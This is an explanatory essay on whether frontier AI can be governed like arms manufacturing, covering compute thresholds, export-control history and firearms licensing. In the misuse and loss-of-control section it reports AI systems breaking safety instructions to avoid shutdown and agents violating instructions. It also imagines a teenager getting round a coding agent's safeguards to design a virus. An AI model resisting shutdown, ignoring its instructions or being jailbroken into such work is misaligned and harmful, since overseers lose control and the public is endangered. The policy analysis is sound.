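# Can advanced AI be regulated the way weapons manufacturing is?

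## The argument for regulating AI like weapons

Weapons-style regulation is the set of legal tools that governments use on companies that make firearms, missiles, tanks and other arms. It consists mostly of lists of controlled items, registers, licences, inspections, export permits, and penalties for companies that don't comply. These tools can work without the state owning the factory. As artificial intelligence (AI) has grown more capable, writers, officials and some of the people who build it have debated whether governments should use the same tools on AI companies.

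A government that controls its arms makers takes six steps, in roughly this order:

1. Define the item. Officials publish a list of the things that count as weapons, so that a manufacturer knows whether the rules apply.
2. License the maker. A licence is official permission without which an activity is illegal. Registration is weaker: the company tells the state who it is and what it makes, and needs no approval for each act.
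3. Inspect and test. Inspectors visit the factory, read its records and try out the product.
4. Control exports. The maker needs a further licence before it sends goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign places or people.
5. Stop copies. Police and customs officers go after stolen, smuggled and home-made versions.
6. Limit the regulator. Courts and legislatures keep officials from turning these powers on companies they happen to dislike.

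### Models, weights and computing power

The argument concerns general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, most of them harmless, without being rebuilt for each one. The same system can draft a letter, translate a contract and write software. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. Few countries produce important models of any kind. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) counts 59 notable models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. Private companies produced 91% of the total.

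A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It consists of layers of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes how an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights during training whenever the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model. Unlike a rifle, weights are data, so a thief can copy them and leave the owner's copy in place.

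Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually written as a power of ten, so 10^26 operations is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, while 100,000 such chips running at full speed would need less than twelve days, which is why developers use huge data centres. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. To a regulator, training is the part of AI that most resembles weapons manufacturing, because it is expensive and hard to hide. Answering one person's question with the finished model takes a tiny fraction of the computation.

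Developers let people use their models in two main ways. With remote access to a closed model, users send requests over the internet and the weights stay on the provider's computers, where staff can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off customers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them privately. The United Nations panel rates a developer's ability to limit misuse as highest for closed models, though still insufficient. It rates that ability as almost none for open-weight models, because other people can retrain a downloaded copy for malicious purposes. Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation.

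### Misuse and loss of control

People who want to treat AI as a weapon worry about two dangers, which they often conflate. One is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system as a tool to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

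Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that acts in ways its makers and users did not intend and cannot stop. The evidence for this risk is weaker, though it has been getting stronger. According to the same survey, which covers research published before December 2025, the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to cause such harm. By July 2026, the United Nations panel was reporting a growing number of cases in which agents violated their instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

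Arms law deals mostly with misuse. A rifle does no harm until someone uses it, so officials concentrate on who may have one. An AI system could escape its developer's control inside the developer's own data centre, before any sale or export, and rules about buyers and borders would come too late. Licensing and inspecting the developer might still catch the problem. The closest equivalent in the arms trade is probably the safety code of an explosives plant.

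### A power that the state cannot tolerate

The comparison with weapons drew wide public attention in March 2026, after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, over limits the company had set on military use. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, made the harshest argument, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. His first premise is that rules count only where somebody has the force to back them. His second is that some weapons are powerful enough to limit what even the United States can do. American forces can bomb Iran, for example, but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. The third premise comes from Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson concludes that if Amodei is right about where the technology is heading, a company that controls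 it is building a power to rival the American military, which no state will tolerate. Either the company accepts a subordinate place, or the government destroys it or removes its leader.

The argument depends on AI becoming powerful enough to rival an army, and Ben Thompson grants that the models of that spring were nowhere near that. It is also more a forecast of how states behave than a case for any particular law, so someone could accept every premise and still not know whether to license AI developers, inspect them or take the contract elsewhere. In the same essay, Thompson favours open models because, he argues, closed ones would give their owners unimaginable power and the best defence against AI will be more AI. Few people reason that way about nuclear bombs, so even for him the comparison seems to apply to who is in charge and not much else.

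In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, economics writer Noah Smith argues that a state must hold a monopoly on the use of force, because a government that a private militia can defeat cannot make laws or keep anyone safe. He says this is why the American right to bear arms has limits. A citizen may own a gun, but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. People in the AI industry expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon. A company that insists on full control of such a system is therefore asking for the equivalent of a private nuclear bomb, and Smith thinks any state, democratic or not, will refuse.

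Regulators could borrow the sliding scale from this argument. Guns, tanks and bombs are treated differently according to how much of the state's strength they would put in private hands, and officials could in principle move AI systems up the same scale as they improve. AI systems would be harder to place on it, because a model's power, unlike a tank's, depends heavily on the task and on the tools and access that somebody gives it. Smith also assumes, as he acknowledges, that the AI obeys its owner, so his argument doesn't cover loss of control.

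### Weapons in everyone's hands

Smith's second argument is about users, and it doesn't depend on AI becoming as strong as an army. A chatbot could teach a person to do harm, but the person still had to do it, whereas AI agents can carry out the work themselves. Smith borrows from Amodei the point that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and that so far the people with the motive have rarely had the ability. He imagines a heartbroken teenager who gets round the safeguards on a coding agent, has it design a lethal virus and tells it to find a laboratory that will post him a sample. He considers some attack of this kind extremely likely, because somebody eventually uses every technology to destroy. Yet the public can use these agents, which he regards as weapons, without licences or monitoring.

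The record of bioterrorism gives some idea of how much the missing skill matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the median death toll of non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero, and treats this as mildly reassuring. The figure could equally support Smith, because if incompetence has kept deaths low, a tool that supplies competence could raise them. Nobody has established how far the need for materials and laboratory work would still stop a beginner with a very good AI system, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found the question difficult to assess.

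Smith raises the best objection to his own case. A driver can steer a car into a crowd, yet the public may own cars, because controlling them like guns would devastate the economy. AI agents promise large economic gains too. Smith answers that agents are probably not regulated as weapons because nobody has yet used one for a massacre, rather than because of these gains. He says the world did not think of airliners as weapons either until 11 September 2001.

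The airliner example does not help him much, though. After the attacks, governments tightened passenger screening and required stronger cockpit doors, but they did not start regulating passenger jets as weapons, and people kept flying. Cars are regulated too, since drivers need licences and owners register their vehicles. So even a terrible attack with an AI agent might lead to rules more like those for aviation or driving than those for tanks.

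### The factory that makes everything

In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, why private firms should build AI for profit if it resembles nuclear weapons, which American law does not let them build. Clark replied that AI is like a single factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons. In his view, earlier technologies were simpler to govern because they came from specific industries and had specific purposes. With AI, society has to work out both how to govern the factory and which of its products may go on general sale.

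His example is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile. They tested how well AI understood nuclear technology and used the results to develop checks to keep Anthropic from releasing models with dangerous knowledge of nuclear weapons. Biology is harder because a system that greatly speeds up biological research may be unsafe to give to everyone but too valuable to withhold entirely, in which case somebody has to choose who gets it.

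This comparison is the closest to ordinary arms manufacturing, where officials oversee a plant and what leaves it, but it still fits badly in places. An arms factory ships finished goods that an inspector can count, while a model produces its output on request, after release, in whatever form the customer asks for. Blocking dangerous output is also much easier while the company keeps the weights to itself, because people who download an open-weight model can train the block away. Clark also has an interest in an arrangement in which the company does most of the sorting and the government helps.

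### AI as industrialisation

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel responds to Ben Thompson. He writes that a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI is closer to industrialisation, which has thousands of applications across the whole economy. Industrialisation also produced aerial bombing, chemical weapons and eventually the nuclear bomb, but free societies banned or regulated particular weapons and uses rather than giving the government the right to requisition any factory it wanted. Patel would do the same with AI. He would ban destructive acts, such as cyberattacks, that would be unacceptable if a human carried them out, and pass laws against government abuse of AI. He would leave the technology itself largely alone because he fears that officials would stretch the vague vocabulary of AI risk to punish their critics.

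Patel concedes that if a single organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, with a lead that let it take over the world, it should not be a private company. But he expects many competing developers, and if the government can buy from half a dozen others, it has little excuse for seizing one. Much of his disagreement with Thompson therefore depends on a forecast about market structure. Competition mainly reassures people who worry about a private tyrant. It does nothing to stop Smith's teenager, and may make matters worse by giving him more suppliers to try.

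AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) agrees with Patel on the main point, denying that AI is a weapon and calling it a general-purpose technology. It notes that having more people with physics doctorates also makes it easier for a country to acquire weapons of mass destruction, yet governments do not regulate doctorates like weapons. One objection is that a doctorate takes years to earn and, unlike an AI model, cannot be copied onto a million computers. The article proposes building on the bodies that already oversee medicines, civil aviation and telecommunications.

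The speed of AI's spread is a problem for the industrial comparison more generally. The United Nations panel also compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, but adds that electricity took decades to reach most households, while OpenAI's ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Lawmakers had generations to find out which industrial products needed their own rules.

Another difficulty with Patel's history is that industrial societies made murder a crime but also license people who manufacture guns and explosives, before anyone gets hurt. Arms regulation is part of how these societies accommodated industry. His analogy therefore leaves room for licensing, as long as the government licenses gunsmiths and not steelworks. Whether that is possible with AI depends on whether anyone can separate a general-purpose model's weapons-related work from everything else it does.

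### Different comparisons, different rules

The choice of comparison decides who has to ask permission. Suppose a company builds a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, which a bank can use to repair its systems and a thief can use to break into them. A government that followed each comparison strictly would end up with something like this:

| | AI as a weapon | AI as a weapons factory | AI as industrialisation |
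|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Needs a licence to build the model and to sell it | Needs a licence and must pass tests before release | Builds and sells the model freely |
| The bank | Applies for permission to use it | Gets remote access after an identity check | Uses it freely |
| A curious hobbyist | Probably goes without | Gets a version with the dangerous functions blocked | Uses it freely |
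| The thief | Breaks the law by having the model at all | Has to get past the checks and the blocks | Breaks the law by attacking the bank |
| Open weights | Illegal without a licence for each holder | Illegal if the model fails the tests | Legal |

The first column would be very unusual as arms law, because over a billion people use conversational AI every week, by the United Nations panel's count, and no state licenses the users of a weapon on that scale. A government could cover only the most dangerous models, but it would then need a way to identify them. The second column puts the burden on a small number of large companies, which regulators normally prefer. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, makes a similar point about AI chips, whose makers would face rules much like those for controlled medicines. The third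 column places no burden on ordinary users and relies on the police, who usually act after the harm is done. It is also the weakest against loss of control, because a ban on destructive uses works only if there is a user to punish. Only the factory column includes routine testing for loss of control before a system is released.

None of these comparisons proves that similar rules would work for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and offers a modest defense of the practice. Analogies can help people describe a new problem, avoid schemes that failed, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. The two technologies don't have to be very alike for this, and their differences can also be instructive. Researchers who saw how hard it would be to monitor software the way inspectors monitor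 nuclear material turned their attention to AI chips. But nuclear history is a single case, and nobody can rerun it without the treaties to see what difference they made.

Ordinary arms regulation provides better evidence because many countries have licensed gun makers and controlled arms exports for decades under different rules, so researchers can compare results. But their findings are about objects made in a workshop and sold one at a time. If licensing keeps guns out of the wrong hands, that is a reason to try it on AI developers. However, gun licensing depends on officials being able to describe the product and on buyers being unable to make a million copies of it, and AI licensing would have to work without either condition.

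## Defining what the law controls

The regulator's first step is to define the controlled item, and weapons law mostly does this by describing hardware.

### Barrels, receivers and payloads

The Gun Control Act, the main federal firearms law in the United States, defines a firearm as a weapon that uses an explosive to expel a projectile, or that somebody could readily convert to do so. It also counts the frame or receiver, which houses the firing mechanism, as a firearm by itself, so Congress did not have to control every part. Under the Act, a shop that sells a bare receiver has sold a firearm, but federal law lets people buy barrels and stocks by mail without a background check.

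US federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles with bump stocks, devices that harness the recoil to knock the trigger against the shooter's finger repeatedly. Federal officials then declared that bump stocks were machine guns. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court read the definition literally and disagreed, because the trigger still moves once for every shot. The definition is clear, but it excludes rifles with bump stocks, which can fire hundreds of rounds a minute and are about as dangerous as the machine guns it covers.

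For exports, the State Department keeps the United States Munitions List, which sorts military goods into 21 categories. Automatic firearms up to .50 calibre are in the first category, larger guns are in the second, and missiles and tanks are in later ones. For components, the list often uses the phrase "specially designed", which covers a part developed for a listed weapon but not an ordinary bolt that happens to fit one. That test is vaguer than a calibre limit, and exporters who are unsure can ask the department for a ruling.

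Missile controls have the clearest numerical thresholds. The Missile Technology Control Regime, through which member countries coordinate missile exports, applies its strictest controls to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The seven founding countries announced these limits in 1987. A simple early nuclear warhead weighed roughly 500 kg, and 300 km was about the shortest range that would matter strategically in a small theatre of war.

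A missile flies farther with a lighter payload. In the 1980s Iraqi engineers roughly halved the weight of the Soviet Scud's warhead, added fuel and doubled the range to about 600 km. A seller could exploit this trade-off by advertising a missile with a heavy warhead and a range of 250 km, knowing that the buyer would fit a lighter one. Members of the regime therefore take the trade-off into account, regardless of the advertised figures. Manufacturers still design missiles to fall just under the regime's limits. Russia, for example, advertises the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg.

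Lines like these can last for decades. An inspector with a tape measure, a set of scales or a test range can check them without trusting the maker's paperwork. The features change slowly, since a new rifle works much like an old one. They also match the danger fairly closely, because a missile that can't lift a nuclear warhead can't deliver one. But drones have made the missile line harder to apply, and in 2020 the United States stopped applying the strictest treatment to those that fly slower than 800 km/h.

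### The limits on exported computers

The closest precedent for AI is the American attempt to control powerful computers, which are also dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military uses. In the 1990s exporters needed a licence for machines above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limit depended on the destination. The most troublesome destinations were in "tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. The main limits for civilian buyers there are listed below, mostly from two reviews by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor: *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002).

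| Date | Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every fifteen months. Military buyers faced a lower limit until August 2000, when officials merged the two limits.

Officials kept raising the limit because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. In the summer of 2000, the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The industry expected 26,000-MTOPS computers, built with eight newer processors, to be widely available early the next year. The government considered such machines impossible to control and set the new limit just above them, at 28,000, with little regard for their military uses. GAO counted 172 known military applications that ran on machines up to the new limit, including 47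 that ran on machines between the old limit and the new one. The president's report to Congress covered 22 of the 172.

The auditors' main finding in 2000 was that the controls did not work, even at the limit then in force. Anyone could link many slower, uncontrolled computers into a cluster, and clusters made of readily available parts had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The unit was also out of date, because it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and took too little account of memory and of the connections between machines. Officials at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, said that clusters were harder to run than to build, so the controls may still have delayed some buyers. Nobody could say by how much, because the government had not worked out which countries could use such computers for which weapons.

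Other reviews reached similar conclusions about the reasons for each increase. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the university study used to justify the 1996 increase lacked evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. The 2002 increase relied on a forecast that computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be widely available, but auditors surveyed ten companies and found only one that had such a machine, IT World Canada reported. By 2006 the government had replaced MTOPS with a new unit, weighted teraflops, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) still found that the president's justification for the limit fell short of what Congress required.

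### Training compute

For AI, legislators have mostly chosen to count operations also, but they count the total used in training rather than the speed of a machine. The EU AI Act sets its line at 10^25 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) explains that models above that line fall into a class with "systemic risk" and that their providers have extra duties. The line works as a presumption. The European Commission can add a model trained with less compute to the class, and a provider can argue that its model doesn't belong there.

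American lawmakers have settled on a training threshold of 10^26 computing operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model above that threshold. The law places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review. New York's law uses the same threshold, and Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

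Counting the operations used to train a model has advantages. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and only a few companies can afford to reach the highest totals. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and that many of the capabilities have harmful uses as well as good ones. The paper still recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

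However, the threshold of 10^26 operations has no physical meaning comparable to the weight of a warhead. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) found no research suggesting that models above this level are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of an earlier California bill had picked the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. An inspector also can't tell from a model's weights how many operations went into training it, so the state depends on the developer's records.

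Those records require some accounting rules. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, notes that SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. Counting these later stages matters because, by estimates Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, they grew from about 1% of training compute to perhaps 10 or 20% by 2025. It is harder to decide whether a company should count the operations it used to generate artificial training data or a run that crashed halfway, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. A company near the threshold would have good reason to choose whichever answers kept it below.

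AI also has a trade-off like the one between a missile's range and payload. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when given more computing power to do so. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Developers can thus make up for a smaller training run by using more computation when the model runs. Missile experts can calculate how much range a missile gains from a lighter warhead, and they judge the missile accordingly. The AI thresholds count only training computation, and nobody has an equally reliable formula for how much computation during use makes up for less training.

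A developer can divide a job among dozens or hundreds of small models that work in parallel, much as computers can be linked in a cluster. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is safer than one large model just because each model took less compute to train. A regulator who checked models one at a time would repeat the mistake that auditors found in the computer controls.

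Some military AI needs very little compute. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes models that Ukraine's armed forces run on modest hardware, each about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. It also mentions a Chinese dataset for training software to spot radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. No plausible compute threshold would cover either one, but existing arms law can treat targeting software as part of the weapon it serves. That weakens these examples as an objection to a compute threshold, which is meant to catch dangerous abilities in systems that nobody designed as weapons.

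### A line that stays put while algorithms improve

Suppose that a developer needs 10^26 operations today to give a model some dangerous ability, and that legislators put their line there. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same ones. They estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a much slower rate, a doubling every 16 months. The operations needed for the same ability would then fall as follows:

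| Time after the law passes | Sixfold a year | Doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| One year | 1.7×10^25 | 5.9×10^25 |
| Two years | 2.8×10^24 | 3.5×10^25 |
| Three years | 4.6×10^23 | 2.1×10^25 |

At the faster rate, the computation needed to train a model with this ability would also fall below the European threshold in less than sixteen months. After two years, a thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second could do the training in about a month, which many companies and some universities could manage. At the slower rate, the European threshold would still cover the ability after four years. The faster rate is probably the better guide to current language models, because the slower one matches a rate that OpenAI measured in 2020 for image recognition.

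Both columns of the table are oversimplified. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. In an invented example, a technique that saves a tenth at 10^20 operations might give a fourfold gain at 10^25. A developer who trains on a smaller budget may therefore benefit less and need more operations than the table suggests. The sixfold figure also describes general performance on tests, and the number of operations needed for a particular ability, such as helping to design a virus, could fall more quickly or more slowly.

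There is now evidence from a frontier company that a threshold of 10^26 training operations misses some frontier models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure already includes the later stages of training, so California's counting rule would not bring those models above the threshold. A commenter there pointed out that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded it.

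If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26 operations, it remains a frontier developer under SB 53 and has to follow the rules for such companies. But the duty to publish a report at release applies only to frontier models, and a Claude model below the line isn't one, however capable it is. Rivals that are smaller or use less computing power could fall outside the law entirely. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models fell below the line even though American government tests found them much easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

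### Can officials keep moving the line?

Supporters of compute thresholds usually reply that governments can change the number, as presidents did with the computer limits seven times between 1993 and 2002. In Europe, the Commission can amend the threshold without a new act of parliament. California's procedure is slower because the legislature has to act on any recommended update. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but an analysis for the California State Assembly describes this as guidance.

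Each time officials changed the limits for computers, they raised them, which pleased exporters and freed more products from control. A threshold that follows a fixed level of AI ability would have to fall instead, by a factor of six a year if Ho and colleagues are right. Each reduction would extend the law to companies it had not covered, and they would presumably object. The history of computer controls offers no precedent for overcoming such objections.

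At the same time, more spending and better chips push more models over any fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to deal with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. So regulators need to lower the threshold to keep watching the same danger, but raise it to keep their workload manageable. Those who controlled computers mainly faced pressure to raise the threshold, and they did.

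One compromise is to tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, for instance by covering every model that used at least a tenth as much compute, which would keep the number of regulated models fairly small. This might suit a law about unknown risks, such as loss of control, which people expect to appear first in the most advanced systems. It would work poorly for known dangers, because a model that can help a novice make a pathogen would no longer be covered once someone trained a much larger one, yet it would be just as dangerous unless defences had improved.

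Revision is also vulnerable to politics when nobody has agreed what the threshold is for. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued export rules covering the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Within four months, under a new president, it announced that it would withdraw them, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials could do this without answering any question about danger because they had never specified which harm the threshold was supposed to prevent. Auditors had found much the same gap in the computer limits, where Congress required a national security justification for each change but did not get a good one.

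A regulator who lowers the threshold also can't recover open-weight models that people have already downloaded. If the government takes two years to notice that a dangerous ability has become cheap to develop, the new threshold will apply only to later models. Revising the threshold can therefore keep the law relevant for closed models and future training runs, but the history of the old computer limits gives little reason to expect officials to revise it in time.

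### Tested capability

A law could instead control models based on what they can do. It could cover any system that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, however little computation went into it. This would be the nearest equivalent to the missile regime's thresholds for range and payload, and better algorithms would not weaken it.

Gupta and Reddie would treat AI as weaponised if somebody intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or if it has an immediate capability to do so, whatever its developer intended. Gaining an asymmetric advantage in a conflict counts too. This definition usefully covers small military systems, but it is very broad. Good translation software might give an army an asymmetric advantage, and "psychological harm" could describe a great deal of social media. A gun maker can check whether a law applies by measuring a barrel, but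 an AI developer could not tell from this definition unless regulators attached specific tests to it, as Gupta and Reddie propose.

The tests are the weak point. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that evaluators get different results for the same AI agent depending on how much computing power they let it use, so a model could pass with a little and fail with more. Regulators could copy the missile regime and judge a system by the most it could do, but nobody knows that maximum in advance, since users often find better tools and methods after release. METR, which evaluates frontier models, has also had trouble keeping up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

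Capability definitions also take effect late, because a dangerous ability may emerge during training, before there is a finished model to test. And, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, if a bad test result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. A legislature could remove some of that incentive by requiring everyone above a fairly low compute threshold to run the tests, and using the results to decide which rules apply. The threshold would then only have to identify models worth examining, which it can do much better than it can identify dangerous ones.

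Pretraining loss is a measure that falls somewhere between compute and capability. It shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower number means a better model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories use it to set common limits, and Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response. Unlike a count of operations, loss would reflect algorithmic progress. But it doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Developers would also have to measure it on the same text for the numbers to be comparable.

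### Use

Patel proposes banning destructive acts and leaving the technology alone. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make a similar but more detailed proposal in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They argue that a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation because its applications have no common purpose. The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft contracts, each with its own risks. These applications share only technical features, such as size and compute, which are poor indicators of any particular harm. They prefer rules for uses and their effects, many of which existing laws on employment, credit or housing already cover.

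The argument is convincing for those everyday harms. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race does the same wrong with a small model as with a large one. But regulating uses isn't necessarily less burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan examined a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses whose AI systems affected access to jobs, loans and similar opportunities. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a firm might have needed this paperwork to post a vacancy on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees it.

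Rules on use also come too late for some of the dangers that prompted the comparison with weapons. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can rarely detect this, and some of them may be its victims.

### The developer as a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate AI companies based on their size. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop AI at the frontier. Spending is much easier for legislators to follow than training methods, and it changes more slowly. The threshold would exempt start-ups, which would let the state's few experts concentrate on the largest developers.

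A law that covers the company can also address risks that don't belong to any single model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, hire a saboteur, or combine two models that are each fairly safe alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a product's safety depends on how the firm behaves from day to day. By contrast, a medicine normally doesn't become riskier because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve medicines one at a time.

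Under weapons law, a gunsmith needs a federal licence because of what he makes, even if he works alone. A test based on a developer's spending would instead exempt those who spend little, which is safe only while dangerous AI remains expensive. Falling training costs would undermine this test, though more slowly than they undermine a compute threshold. It would also miss anyone who retrains an open-weight model or steals a closed one.

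Anthropic (2026) would combine the two tests. Its framework, published in June, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. The company adds that a capability threshold may become necessary as dangerous models come to need less compute. It is right to acknowledge this, but the income and spending tests would still exempt a small firm with a very dangerous model.

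A definition based on the company is probably the best of the four for licensing and inspection, because officials mainly need to know which companies to license and inspect. They can then examine everything those companies build, including models below any compute threshold. Export control is more difficult, because a customs officer or a cloud provider has to decide whether a particular file or service may go to a particular customer, and they can't decide that from the size of the company that made it. Exports need a definition of the item itself, and governments have so far based that definition on compute.

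## Licensing firearms and tank makers, and what it achieves

Anyone who makes guns for sale in the United States, from a one-man workshop to a listed company, needs a federal licence. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), an agency of the Justice Department, issues and can revoke these licences. By contrast, the government owns the factory that makes tanks and decides who may buy them.

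### Getting the licence

ATF's *Apply for a License* describes the procedure. The applicant sends a form with a fee, fingerprints and a photograph. ATF runs a background check on every "responsible person", meaning anyone with the power to direct how the business handles firearms, which can include directors and shareholders. An investigator from the nearest field office then interviews the applicant in person, goes over the federal, state and local rules, and recommends whether to grant the licence. The process takes about 60 days.

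The conditions are modest. Under the U.S. Code, applicants must have business premises, must be legally allowed to have guns, and must not have wilfully broken the gun laws or lied on the form. Officials can't refuse an application on the grounds that the country already has enough gun makers or that a new rifle looks too dangerous. If they don't decide within 60 days, the applicant can ask a court to make them. According to ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*, the agency approved 6,347 applications after inspections that year and denied 14. Applicants abandoned or withdrew another 2,201, some probably because they expected a refusal.

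Dealers go through the same procedure. Terrence Robinson, a former ATF inspector, told ProPublica about an applicant who planned to sell guns from his flat in downtown Baltimore. Robinson objected, but his supervisor told him to approve the licence because the man was a citizen and had passed the background check. Licensing gives the state a name and an address it can inspect, and it keeps out many people with criminal records. It doesn't involve judging whether the product is safe enough to sell.

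### Serial numbers, records and sales

A licensed maker must mark every gun. ATF's *Identification of firearms and armor piercing ammunition by licensed manufacturers* requires a serial number on the frame or receiver that the maker can't use on any other gun. The number must be at least 0.003 inches deep and at least a sixteenth of an inch high. For ordinary guns, the maker must add it within seven days of finishing the weapon, or before the weapon leaves the premises if that is sooner.

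The maker also keeps a record of each gun it makes and where the gun goes. It reports its production to ATF every year by 1 April, and any missing or stolen gun within 48 hours, according to ATF's *Data & Statistics*. A licensed business that sells to a member of the public must check the buyer's identification, have the buyer fill in a form, and contact the national background check system. Federal law doesn't require a private owner who occasionally sells a gun to do any of this.

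When police find a gun at a crime scene, they can send its serial number to ATF, which received 654,879 such requests in fiscal year 2025. ATF asks the maker which wholesaler or shop bought the gun and follows the records to the first retail buyer. It can't look up the owner directly because a 1986 law prevents a federal registry of ordinary guns. To comply, ATF uses software with some features disabled, including the search function, as its former director, Steve Dettelbach, told Congress.

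The records are much less useful after the first sale. In more than half of the trace requests from 2022 and 2023, the person who had the gun was not the buyer, according to the Justice Department. Owners and businesses reported nearly 1.1 million guns stolen between 2019 and 2023, and 95% of the reports were of thefts from private citizens.

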